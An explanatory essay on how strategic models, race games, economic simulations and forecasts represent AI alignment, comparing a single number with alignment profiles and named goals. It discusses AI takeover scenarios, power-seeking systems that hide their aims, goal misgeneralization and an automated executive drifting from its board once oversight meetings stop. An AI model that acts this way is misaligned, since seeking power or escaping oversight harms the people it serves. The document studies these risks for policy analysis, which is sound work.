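# Should AI alignment be represented as one number in strategic models and simulations?

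## What it means to put alignment into a model

AI alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people want it to do. Economists, strategists and forecasters who model a world with advanced AI have to decide how the AI behaves before they can run their models. Many of them represent its alignment with a single number, called an *alignment parameter*, such as a probability that the AI is safe or a safety level between 0 and 1. Whether one number is enough is a dispute about modelling, but it has consequences for policy because people build these models to help decide how fast to develop AI and how much to spend on making it safe.

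A modeller who leaves alignment out still implicitly assumes a value for it. The research organisation Epoch AI built *GATE* (2025) to simulate how AI automation would change the economy. In the model, investment increases computing power, which allows more tasks to be automated, which raises output, and no AI system ever works against the people using it. Epoch AI's long list of the model's limitations includes scarce training data and workers who cannot easily change jobs, but not misalignment. In effect, the simulation treats every AI as perfectly aligned. Users can try a cap on large training runs, but the simulation can only show the cap slowing growth, not preventing a disaster.

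### The tools and what people use them for

An *integrated assessment model* combines several domains, such as technology, the economy and risk, so that its users can compare policies. These models come from climate economics. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) describes how economists use them to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming, and to put a price on the harm done by one more tonne of carbon. Epoch AI applied the method to AI to estimate how fast automation might spread and how it would affect output and investment. Other growth models focus on the danger from AI. Jones (2023) asked under what conditions society should continue rapid AI progress or stop it. Misalignment can enter such a model as a *hazard*, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Cai's review includes a climate model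 in which the hazard of an irreversible tipping point rises with the temperature.

GATE has a single benevolent planner, so modellers can't use it to study rivals who push each other to move faster. They use a *race game* instead, a game-theory model in which rivals choose between developing AI faster and developing it more safely. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, model two countries choosing between a baseline and an accelerated strategy and ask when cooperation between them would be stable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, starts from a one-shot game between the United States and China. In that game, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other.

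A *tabletop exercise* is a wargame in which people, rather than equations, determine what governments, companies and AI systems do in a scenario. The organisers want to learn what decision-makers would do under pressure and with poor information, and to find options nobody had thought of. They still have to decide how the AI behaves. An umpire can roll a die against a set probability that the AI is aligned when it goes live, which is enough to determine whether disaster strikes. Alternatively, the umpire can hand the person playing the AI a card describing its goals, which gives that player a reason to lie, bargain or wait.

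Forecasting tools estimate how likely an outcome is and when it might happen. A forecaster usually breaks the question into steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, someone might put 60 per cent on companies building a very powerful system by some date, 20 per cent on that system being misaligned if they do, and 50 per cent on nobody correcting the fault in time, which gives a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe. Alignment is one of the probabilities being multiplied, and the forecaster does not have to specify what goals the misaligned system would have.

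So the tools require different information about the AI. An economist choosing a level of safety spending needs only an expected loss. The writer of a race game also needs to know who bears that loss and how much caution slows a competitor down. The wargame's organisers need a description of the AI that is close to a character.

### Four quantities under one name

Suppose a city is considering buying an AI system, Ledger, to pay its bills. If Ledger works as intended, it will save the city 100 million dollars over its life. If it turns against the city's interests, it could empty the treasury and lose the city 2 billion dollars. An analyst reports that Ledger's alignment is 0.9.

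The 0.9 may be a *probability*, meaning a 90 per cent chance that Ledger works entirely as intended and a 10 per cent chance that it turns against the city. The city should then not buy, because the expected gain of 90 million is smaller than the expected loss of 200 million. It may be a *degree*, meaning that Ledger certainly falls a tenth short of what the city wants. On the simplest reading, the city then saves 90 million instead of 100 million and should buy. It may be a measure of *effort*, meaning that the developer took nine-tenths of the precautions open to it. Nobody can work out savings or losses from that without a curve that links precautions to risk. If the skipped tenth included the one test that would have caught the fault, the other precautions may have reduced the risk very little. Or 0.9 may be the *cost* of an alignment failure as a multiple of the gain from success, in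 which case a higher number is worse. A failure would then lose 90 million, not 2 billion, and the city should buy if the chance of success is above about 47 per cent.

The remedies differ too. If the city faces a probability of a shortfall, it should pay for tests that could reveal which version of Ledger it is getting. If the shortfall is certain, those tests would reveal nothing new, and the city would do better to keep Ledger away from the work it does badly. If the problem is low effort, the remedy is more effort. If failure is expensive, the remedy is to limit how much Ledger can pay out in a day.

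Published models often use one variable for both a developer's safety effort and its probability of avoiding disaster. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 race game, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates, each competitor chooses a safety level between 0 and 1 that also represents how likely it is to avoid disaster. Competitors lower their safety level to improve their odds of winning, and their rivals then do the same.

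Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, keep that merger and reduce the choice to two values. A state that pauses work on superintelligence has a safety level of 1, and a state that races has 0.85, which stands for a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They base the 15 per cent on surveys of experts, noting that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent and that an earlier survey gave 31 per cent for bad or extremely bad outcomes. These forecasts are beliefs about how AI will turn out overall. They do not measure how much risk a particular set of precautions removes, which a policymaker would want to know before choosing one. Each state in the game ends with a safe win, a safe loss or ruin, so 0.85 is the chance of avoiding catastrophe rather than the degree to which an AI is aligned.

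Roussel and colleagues do treat the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence separately. They measure it against the value of winning the race safely, which they set at 1, and they let it exceed 1. If it couldn't, they point out, an uncontrolled system could be no worse than living under a victorious rival. Their main finding, that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, depends on this harm being high enough while a racing state's safety level stays at 0.85.

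A model also has to specify who is harmed by misalignment. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that a misaligned system harms winner and loser alike, so a country gains no protection from its rival's mistakes by holding back. The same paper measures safety effort as lost speed through an "alignment tax", the progress a developer gives up by stopping to test for safety. The RAND game by Abraham and colleagues groups the risk of unaligned AI with the risks of amateurs misusing AI to build weapons and of war between great powers. A reader would have to separate these risks to learn what better alignment alone would change.

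Effort can also be measured in money. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from what people would pay to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death, which is about $100,000 each, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk. Jones adds that the answer depends on how effective the spending is. In the fuller model, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered, even if future generations are given no value. A modeller who uses one symbol for both effort and the probability of safety fixes that effectiveness in advance, perhaps without noticing.

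### Whose wishes, and how much of them

All four quantities require a *principal*, the person or group whose goals an AI system should serve, as an estate agent should serve the homeowner. *Operator alignment* means that the system does what the party running it wants. A courier who delivers every parcel on time is aligned with the courier company in this sense. *Social alignment* also requires the system to respect the interests of everyone it affects, so the courier lacks it if he parks across wheelchair ramps to stay on schedule. The AI researcher Andrew Critch drew attention to this difference in a 2021 forum post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which mentions AI systems that "do what their users want them to do" and still lead to the sacrifice of long-term values.

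*Partial alignment* is alignment in some goals, situations or respects but not others. A babysitter who follows the parents' rules about food but ignores bedtime is partly aligned with them. A system can become partly aligned through *goal misgeneralization*, in which it keeps its skills in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its training was supposed to give it. For example, a dog that has learned to fetch the newspaper from the front path may bring in the whole street's newspapers after the family moves to a terrace. It still fetches well, but it learned to bring any newspaper rather than only its owners', and at the old house both goals led to the same behavior.

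An *alignment profile* lists separate scores or facts about a system's alignment without averaging them, much as a school report lists a pupil's grade in each subject. Averaging even two scores can hide an important difference. The essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem* separates avoiding an AI takeover from getting the benefits of superintelligent AI, because one can happen without the other. For example, a system that is locked in a box and never consulted does not take over, but it provides no benefit either. If it scores 1 for safety and 0 for benefit, it has the same average as a system that provides great benefits and then seizes power.

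An average can sometimes be a *sufficient summary*, meaning a single number that leads a model to the same recommended action as the fuller description would. A child's temperature is usually a sufficient summary for deciding whether to send the child to school, but a poor one for choosing a medicine. Epoch AI's GATE model similarly assumes that one number, "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), can represent everything an AI can do. Epoch AI defends this with evidence that computing power predicts performance well. It also concedes that a single index does not clearly distinguish improvements that make old tasks cheaper from breakthroughs that open up new ones, so automation could arrive earlier or later than the index suggests.

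Cai separates parameter uncertainty, where a quantity has a true value that nobody knows, from structural uncertainty, where the form of the model may be wrong. Running a model with alignment at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 addresses only parameter uncertainty. Whether alignment should be one quantity is a structural question, and the only way to test it is to build a version of the model with more than one alignment quantity and compare the resulting advice.

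A similar but separate debate concerns the signals developers use in training. Developers commonly score a language model's answers with a single number, the reward, and adjust the model to increase it. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *General Alignment Has Hit a Ceiling; Edge Alignment Must Be Taken Seriously* that a single reward cannot represent conflicting values. For example, when a security expert asks for code to analyse a software flaw, answering would be helpful but may be unsafe. If the reward is a weighted sum of the two values, enough helpfulness can outweigh a serious breach of safety. They want training to keep the values separate and, where the stakes are high, to treat safety as a limit that no amount of helpfulness can override.

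They may be right, but that would not settle how to represent alignment in a race game, because a reward shapes the system, while an alignment parameter describes the result for someone deciding what to do about it. A company could train a system on twenty separate objectives, and a strategist could still sensibly write "15 per cent chance of disaster". A system trained on one reward could go wrong in several unrelated ways and need a profile rather than a single number. Their point about weighted sums does, however, apply to an alignment parameter made by averaging separate scores, because a good score in one part can hide a ruinous one in another.

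### Yes or no, or how much?

Critch's post set off a long argument about whether alignment comes in degrees. In its stories, companies hand their management over to AI, trade more and more with one another, and eventually use up the resources people need to stay alive. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that ordinary misalignment already explained the disaster. He asked why a company would maximise production if its AI were aligned with its shareholders. Critch answered that Christiano was using the word "as a boolean", a property a system either has or lacks, while he meant a quantity ("how aligned is the system?") or the process of raising it. He expected research to find ways to raise the quantity but not to guarantee perfection. He also thought it unsafe to treat a value very close to 1 as 1, since small shortfalls compound over many decisions.

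Their test case was an automated chief executive. At first it meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. Because the meetings slow the company down and competitors have dropped theirs, the board tells the executive to carry on without them. Critch called this executive highly but imperfectly aligned, since it was following instructions. Christiano called it plainly misaligned. He considered it a textbook case, because the executive kept the owners content from one decision to the next while drifting away from what they really wanted. Another commenter suggested that the answer might depend on how much work the meetings took. If a small team could correct the executive in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned. If the correction took a large share of the work of training it, Christiano's description fitted better.

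Christiano and Critch disagreed less than their vocabulary suggests. Christiano said he was content to speak of degrees, and thought they both agreed that alignment was "even messier than a single scalar". Critch said a yes-or-no use would make sense if systems that are aligned well enough tend to correct themselves the rest of the way, because "aligned" can then mean close enough for that to happen. He doubted that the margin was wide. He also admitted that he sometimes used "misaligned" as a yes-or-no word, because people agree more easily on what is misaligned than on what is aligned. *Is alignment even falsifiable*, another forum post, starts from that asymmetry. A model that shows no evidence of misalignment may still be misaligned in some way, so "not misaligned" is a weaker claim than "aligned", and the post looks for a richer vocabulary in which a statement can be true in some regions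 and not in others.

How a modeller defines alignment determines what else the model must contain. If alignment is yes-or-no, a probability can represent all the uncertainty about it, and the system itself is simple to model. If alignment comes in degrees, the modeller needs a rule for how a shortfall affects what happens, and Critch and Christiano could not agree on such a rule even for a single chief executive.

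People who build and criticise these models can take three broad positions. The first is that a single number is enough for most strategic questions, and that more detail would only make a guess look more precise. The second is that modellers should specify the goal the AI actually has, or break alignment into separate questions and answer each. The third is that they should score the AI separately on several dimensions of alignment.

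They part on four questions:

- Do the parts of alignment rise and fall together? If they do, one number loses little. Statisticians can measure this as *effective dimensionality*, the number of independent directions along which a set of correlated scores really varies. A *common-cause failure*, in which one underlying fault makes several systems or safeguards fail together, would be a reason to expect few.
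- What does a partly aligned system do? It might deliver most of the value its principal hoped for, or almost none.
- Whom does the system serve? A high score for operator alignment can sit beside a low one for social alignment.
- Which modelling choices change the advice? If swapping a number for a profile leaves the recommended action where it was, the number was a sufficient summary for that decision.

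## The case for one number

Modellers may think alignment is complex and still give it a single number, because they believe that more detail would not change the answer to their question or that nobody knows the detail well enough to quantify it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) list several ways to refine their model of competing AI teams, such as making each team's information less precise, but leave them out because "the simple model is enough to gain useful insights". Roussel and colleagues also list possible extensions to their model, but warn that complications can make a model more opaque and less widely applicable.

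Models that use one number appeal in large part because readers can check them. In the simplest ones, the recommendation depends on one inequality, and anyone who doubts an assumption can change it and redo the calculation by hand. Large models don't allow that. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes *GATE*, the organisation's simulation of AI automation, as having over forty parameters, a clunky numerical solution method, and add-ons that can make it unstable. If a model that size implied that a government should slow down, few ministers could find out which assumption was responsible.

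A single number also gives people a threshold to argue about. Suppose caution is the better choice in a model whenever the expected harm from racing is above 0.8. If one official estimates the harm at 2 and another at 20, they can agree on caution without settling their disagreement, because both estimates are above the threshold. With five numbers, the threshold becomes a surface in five dimensions, and it is hard to say what the officials would have to agree on.

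Another reason to use one number is that there is little evidence for estimating several. Experts have offered many estimates of the overall chance of an AI catastrophe, from zero to near certainty. Growiec and Prettner (2026) split that chance into four steps in *The Economics of p(doom)*, but they knew of nobody who had asked experts about the steps, so they chose illustrative values themselves. Replacing one disputed number with four invented ones makes a model look more precise without adding information about the world.

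### When one number loses nothing

The argument has an exact form. Let *a* stand for a system's full alignment profile and *d* for a decision the model compares, such as racing or pausing. The model gives each decision a payoff U(d, a). Suppose some function f turns the profile into a single number, and the payoff depends on the profile only through that number:

U(d, a) = V(d, f(a)) for every decision d.

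Then f(a) is a sufficient summary. If two systems have the same f(a), each decision has the same payoff with either system, so the best decision is also the same, however much their profiles differ.

Suppose Ledger, the city's bill-paying system, might turn out to be a thief, or gullible enough to pay any forged invoice it receives. Either fault would cost the city 2 billion dollars, and the two never occur together. If the city can only buy or not buy, the analyst can add the two chances and ignore the split. If the total is 10 per cent, the city should not buy, whether that is 9 per cent theft and 1 per cent gullibility or the reverse.

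Now suppose the city can also pay 10 million dollars for a control. The control stops a thieving Ledger from stealing, so that Ledger saves money as normal, but it has no effect on forged invoices. If Ledger has a 9 per cent chance of being a thief and a 1 per cent chance of being gullible, buying it with the control brings an expected gain of 69 million dollars. If those chances are reversed, it brings an expected loss of 99 million. The total is 10 per cent in both cases, so the city can no longer decide from the total alone. Whether one number is enough therefore depends on the available options as well as on the AI.

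Modellers often don't need the full condition, because a number that gets the payoffs slightly wrong is good enough if it ranks the options correctly. They may need more if they are unsure of the number itself. They can then use its average if payoffs change in proportion to the number, but not if the decision-maker gives the worst case more weight than its probability.

The condition holds if we assume that the future is either safe or catastrophic, that every catastrophe is equally bad, and that every safe outcome is as good as alignment could make it. The probability of catastrophe is then the only fact about alignment needed to calculate the payoffs, whether or not the parts of alignment rise and fall together. The models below make some form of this assumption.

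### One inequality for two countries

Abraham and colleagues deliberately kept their game simple. The two countries each choose once between the baseline and accelerated strategies, without knowing the other's choice. Accelerating takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. The country that gets there first receives a payoff A, and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives.

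Abraham and colleagues leave these quantities as letters. For example, if A is 10, B is 6 and x is 0.3, one country's expected payoffs are as follows.

| This country | Its rival | Expected payoff | If c = 0.5 | If c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 8 | 8 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 6.7 | 6.2 |
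| Accelerated | Accelerated | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 7.5 | 7 |

If a country's rival has chosen the baseline, accelerating raises the country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 0.7. Being first is worth 4 more than being second, so the country gains 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, minus the cost c. In symbols, the second row minus the first is (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c, and the country should accelerate if this is positive.

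If the rival accelerates, the country pays c whatever it does, so c drops out of the comparison. Accelerating raises its chance of being first from 0.3 to 0.5, which is again worth 0.8, and it should always do so. Racing is therefore the *dominant strategy*, the best choice regardless of what the rival does, exactly when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

With c at 0.5 the countries are in a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but when both accelerate they get 7.5 each instead of the 8 they would get if both held back. With c at 1 they are in a *coordination game*. Each now does best by doing what its rival does, so both accelerating and both holding back are stable outcomes. Holding back is better for both, but they will only do it if each trusts the other to do the same, which is why Abraham and colleagues put so much weight on verification.

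They also consider countries that invest round after round until AGI arrives. Let p be the chance that it does not arrive in a given round. In a round without AGI, each country earns C if both hold back, and a country that accelerates alone earns F. If the countries commit to a strategy at the start, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, the second bracket is 0.3. If AGI has an even chance of arriving in each round, restraint has to yield at least 0.3 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is one in ten, about 0.03 is enough, so countries that believe AGI is far away need only a small reward for caution.

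The parameter c combines the expected losses from misalignment, misuse and war. Within the game, c is a sufficient summary because the payoffs depend only on the total, so 0.9 from misalignment and 0.1 from misuse produce the same payoff table as the reverse. It also combines likelihood with severity, since a 1 per cent chance of losing 100 and a 50 per cent chance of losing 2 both make c equal to 1.

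The merger matters more to someone who wants to judge a safety programme. Suppose c is 1, with 0.3 from misalignment and 0.7 from everything else. A breakthrough that eliminated misalignment would reduce c to 0.7, below the threshold of 0.8. Two countries that had trusted each other to hold back would then race and end up with 7.3 each instead of 8.

Abraham and colleagues list the simplification among the game's limits, saying it reduces the trade-offs to "just two key variables", the first-mover advantage and the global cost of an unaligned or uncontrolled AGI (c, which their set-up defines more broadly). They suggest letting c differ between countries, or letting it rise when both accelerate. Doing both for each of the three dangers would replace one number with twelve, none of which anyone has measured, and splitting the payoffs by whom the AI serves would add more.

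### Letting the competitors choose their risk

The RAND game attaches a fixed penalty to acceleration. This family of models began with a 2013 report by Armstrong and colleagues, the first version of the race model they published in 2016. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

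If the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, a short calculation gives their choice. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Replacing a rival's victory with its own is worth s times e, so the gain is εse/μ. The price is an extra chance ε of disaster in the one case in n where it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. The team stops cutting corners when the two are equal, at

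s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this formula gives more than 1.

With two teams, enmity of 1 and μ of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. Halving the enmity between the two teams restores full safety. With enmity at 1, the two teams' chance of disaster rises from 50 per cent to two thirds if each learns its own capability, or if everyone's capability is public. A team that knows it is weak, or knows that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks.

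The finding about information is a good example of what simple models can offer. Few people would have guessed it, it follows from a page of algebra, and a reader can trace it to its cause without any account of what a misaligned AI would want. It does depend on the scale Armstrong and colleagues chose, on which every gain in speed reduces safety by the same amount. That scale can't represent a precaution that takes no time or a shortcut that does no harm.

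### When pausing is in a state's interest

Roussel and colleagues allow only two points on this scale, 1 for pausing and 0.85 for racing, and add a winner's advantage, W. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and an uncontrolled superintelligence costs both states C. State i's expected payoff against state j is

P(i wins) × [s_i − (1 − s_i)C] + P(i loses) × [s_j(1 − W) − (1 − s_j)C].

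The winner's safety level determines the risk for both states, so the second bracket contains the rival's s. A state's chance of winning depends on how far ahead it is, whether it races, and σ, a measure of technological uncertainty. When σ is 0.1 and the states are level, a state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82 per cent of the time.

Suppose the states are level and the winner takes all, so that W is 1. If both pause, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that breaks the pause has an expected payoff of 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is less than 0.5 when C is above about 1.59. So neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good.

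Pausing alone is much harder to justify. The rival keeps racing and will probably win, so the chance of catastrophe falls only from 15 per cent to about 12 per cent, and C has to reach about 8.86 before that reduction is worth the likely defeat.

Roussel and colleagues call the situation *Preemption* when C is below 1.59 and both states race. Between 1.59 and 8.86 is *Trust*, where a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, much like the coordination game above. Above 8.86 is *Safe Harmony*, where each state pauses whatever the other does. *Subversion* arises only when one state has a lead. With a lead of 0.2 on the model's scale and C between about 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the trailing state races because it has no other way to catch up.

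Anyone can test how much the result depends on an assumption. Reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the threshold for a stable mutual pause from 1.59 to 0.81. Doubling σ lowers it to 0.76, because a state that is unsure what it takes to win gains less from a sprint. Replacing the assumed 15 per cent risk with the survey figures of 5 and 31 per cent changes the threshold to 2.93 and 0.54 respectively.

The threshold for a lone pause moves the other way, rising from about 5.2 at a 5 per cent risk to 22.6 at 31 per cent. In this model a state that takes more risk also moves faster, so a rival that takes more risk is more likely to win whatever the cautious state does. A model with separate numbers for risk and speed might not produce this odd result, but the compact formula makes it easy to find.

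Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see C as high. They cite more than 30,000 signatures on a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, opinion polls, and the creation of national AI safety institutes. With one key variable, they know what evidence to look for, but the evidence they cite is only loosely related to C. A person who tells a pollster that AI threatens humanity may think that a catastrophe has become more likely (a lower s), not that it would be worse (a higher C). As the lone-pause figures show, a lower s can make a state less willing to stop by itself.

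### A danger that cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a much gloomier conclusion with similar ingredients. Here the alignment parameter is π, the probability that an AGI is aligned when someone deploys it. It grows with the time τ spent on safety research:

π = 1 − exp(−λτ),

where λ is the rate at which research pays off. If λ is 0.2 a year, eight years of research bring π to about 0.8, and another eight bring it to 0.96.

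Let V be the value of an aligned AGI, I the cost of the leader's investment, and D the damage that each side suffers from a misaligned one. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D.

The damage term is the same whether a country leads or follows, so it cancels when the two payoffs are compared, and the country deploys as soon as V is above I/π. Considered on its own, deployment has a positive expected payoff only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Values of V between these two thresholds form the paper's "suicide region", where each side rushes to deploy a system even though it expects to lose by doing so.

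The region can be wide. For example, if π is 0.8, I is 8 and D is 100, countries deploy once V reaches 10, although deployment isn't worth it even to the winner until V reaches 35. A planner who counted the damage to both countries would wait until V reached 60. If the catastrophe is ten times larger, with D at 1,000, the winner's threshold rises to 260 and the planner's to 510, but the countries still deploy at 10.

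In the RAND game, a high enough c makes restraint stable, so the two models seem to lead to opposite conclusions about whether fear of disaster can slow a race. They differ over whether the rival might hold back, not over alignment. In the RAND game, the danger cancels out when the rival accelerates and counts only when the rival holds back, because then a country can prevent it by holding back as well. The suicide-region model compares leading with following in a race already under way, so somebody always deploys. Splitting alignment into twenty parts would not reconcile the two models. A simple model makes it easy to see that a policymaker needs to know whether the rival would stop too.

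The cancellation also requires both sides to be equally good at safety. If a country believes that its own system has probability π₁ of being aligned and its rival's has π₂, the advantage of leading becomes

π₁V − I + D(π₁ − π₂),

and the damage is back. With π₁ at 0.8 and π₂ at 0.7, the last term is worth 10, more than the investment of 8. The country would deploy a system of no economic value just to stop its rival from deploying a worse one. The paper calls this a "saviour premium". If the country thought itself the less careful of the two, with the figures reversed, it would wait until V was about 26. One number for alignment is then too few, though one for each developer is enough.

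*Strategic Preemption* uses the model to compare remedies. A liability of twice D that falls only on the country that deploys would make it wait as long as the planner would, although, as the paper notes, nobody could post collateral on that scale. Guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize, about 42 per cent in the example above, would also work. According to the paper, a "warning shot", a limited disaster that convinces everyone that D is larger than they thought, would probably do little. That follows if people revise only D. If the accident also lowered their estimate of π from 0.8 to 0.4, the value at which they deploy would double from 10 to 20.

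### How much risk a planner would accept

There are no rivals in the model by Growiec and Prettner. A benevolent planner decides whether to develop transformative AI, which they define as AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. They assume that growth can explode only if such an AI takes over the important decisions, because slow human decision-making would otherwise hold the economy back. The chance of catastrophe has four ingredients: p1, that transformative AI arrives; p2, that it takes over; p3, that its goals are misaligned when it does; and p4, that it starts out aligned but is not *corrigible*, meaning that it cannot adjust its goals when circumstances show them to be mistaken. The total is

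p(doom) = p1 p2 p3 + p1 p2 (1 − p3) p4.

Their simplest welfare test needs only p3, the risk of misalignment. Let W₀ be the value of a future without a takeover, in which consumption grows by 1.75 per cent a year, and W_A the value of a future under an aligned AI, in which it grows much faster. Extinction has a value of zero. The planner should go ahead if (1 − p3)W_A exceeds W₀, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − W₀/W_A.

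How much extinction risk a planner would accept depends heavily on how much the planner values growing richer. Suppose an aligned AI would bring growth of 30 per cent a year and the planner discounts the future at 3 per cent a year. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, the planner would accept up to a 45 per cent chance of immediate extinction. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the limit falls to 0.28 per cent, and with a coefficient of 2 it is about 0.001 per cent. When the coefficient is above 1, welfare has a ceiling, so no amount of growth can make up for a serious risk of extinction. Describing the AI in more detail would not help settle which coefficient to use, because the coefficient reflects how much extra wealth is worth to people.

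Growiec and Prettner describe the AI in more detail. It might care nothing for people, or it might pursue a version of human welfare that omits something essential, such as fresh water, or includes something lethal. It might also overlook the side effects of growth, or stop working after people have come to depend on it. The lethal scenarios enter the welfare formula through M(t), the probability that humanity is still alive at time t. M(t) is therefore sufficient here, but it is a curve rather than a single number.

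The timing of extinction can reverse the planner's decision. With growth held at 30 per cent, the discount rate at 3 per cent and risk aversion at 1.5, the planner accepts at most a 0.28 per cent chance of immediate extinction, and so rejects a 1 per cent chance. If the extinction would come 50 years after the takeover, because an aligned AI proved impossible to correct, the planner accepts up to about 1.2 per cent. The planner therefore makes opposite decisions about two systems with the same 1 per cent chance of doom, so p(doom) is not a sufficient summary even in a model that economists built around it.

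The p(doom) figure also leaves out the chance that a takeover goes well. Setting all four ingredients at 0.5 gives a p(doom) of 19 per cent and a 6 per cent chance of a good takeover. Setting p1 at 1, p2 at 0.8 and the other two at 0.1 gives a p(doom) of 15 per cent and a 65 per cent chance of a good takeover. Growiec and Prettner note that scenarios with the same p(doom) can differ in growth and welfare. The case for one number still holds if the modeller chooses the number to suit the decision. For example, p3 is enough for a planner who faces a single gamble at the moment of takeover.

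### A large model without the number

*GATE* has no alignment variable. Its planner divides each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, hardware research and software research, and divides computing power between training AI systems and running them. The planner has no option to spend on safety. Its goal is to maximize the discounted value of consumption, with no term for the chance that people survive.

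Epoch AI does not present the model's predictions as its own forecasts, and a simulation of growth can reasonably leave out catastrophe if nobody uses it to decide how fast to develop AI. Epoch AI's reason for keeping a single index of effective compute resembles the argument for a single alignment parameter. It says that modelling the different kinds of algorithmic progress separately would be "infeasible" because researchers know too little about them.

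Users could add a crude version of the missing number without changing the code, by raising the discount rate. A constant chance of extinction each year, with extinction counted as zero, has the same effect on the planner's goal as a higher discount rate. GATE's default rate is 5 per cent and the recommended range goes up to 7, so users could add a hazard of 2 per cent a year and stay within it. The planner would then invest less for the future, but it still could not make AI safer, because nothing in the model connects the hazard to what the planner does. For that, GATE would need at least one more number, for how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard.

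## The case for named goals and separate questions

Even with a hazard of extinction added to GATE, its users would not know what the dangerous AI was trying to do. Some forecasters and wargame designers think they need to know this, so they replace the single number with a short list of cases, such as an AI that wants what its developers intended, one that wants high scores and one that wants influence. Others break the path to catastrophe into separate questions and answer them one at a time.

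A list of cases fits into the same arithmetic as a single number. Let g stand for one of the cases and P(g) for its probability. The value of a decision d is then the sum, over all the cases, of

P(g) × U(d, g).

A model with only two cases, aligned and misaligned, is the familiar gamble with one probability. As with the thieving and the gullible Ledger, adding cases can change the advice only if the AI would respond differently across them to something the decision-maker could do. People who favour named goals expect such differences to be common, because an AI with goals can react to tests, threats and offers.

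### Six questions about power-seeking

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, estimated the chance that AI systems will have permanently taken power from humanity by 2070. The report concerns systems that make plans, understand what they would gain from having power over people, and outperform the best people at work that brings power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

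| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
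| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent and thought it should probably be a point or two higher, to allow for disasters that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Only the third premise is directly about how hard alignment is, and it is narrower than most alignment parameters. Carlsmith asks whether an AI would seek power in unintended ways in the situations it will actually meet, not how closely its behaviour matches what people want. That depends on its objectives, capabilities and circumstances, so developers who can't control the objectives may still be able to control the other two. The premise also depends on the people deploying the system. They might find a dangerous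 system attractive because it hides its aims, because it is profitable and they overrate their control over it, or because they expect a competitor to take the same risk.

Two forecasters whose totals match can still see where they disagree if they keep the premises separate. Suppose a second forecaster thinks alignment is harder than Carlsmith does and gives the third premise 80 per cent, but trusts governments to contain the damage and gives the fifth 20 per cent. The second forecaster's total is also 5.1 per cent. If the first four premises came true, however, Carlsmith's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would be 38 per cent and the second forecaster's would be 19 per cent. They would also value an emergency shutdown plan differently. If the plan reduced the probability of the fifth premise to 10 per cent, Carlsmith's original total would fall to 1.3 per cent and the second forecaster's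 to 2.6 per cent.

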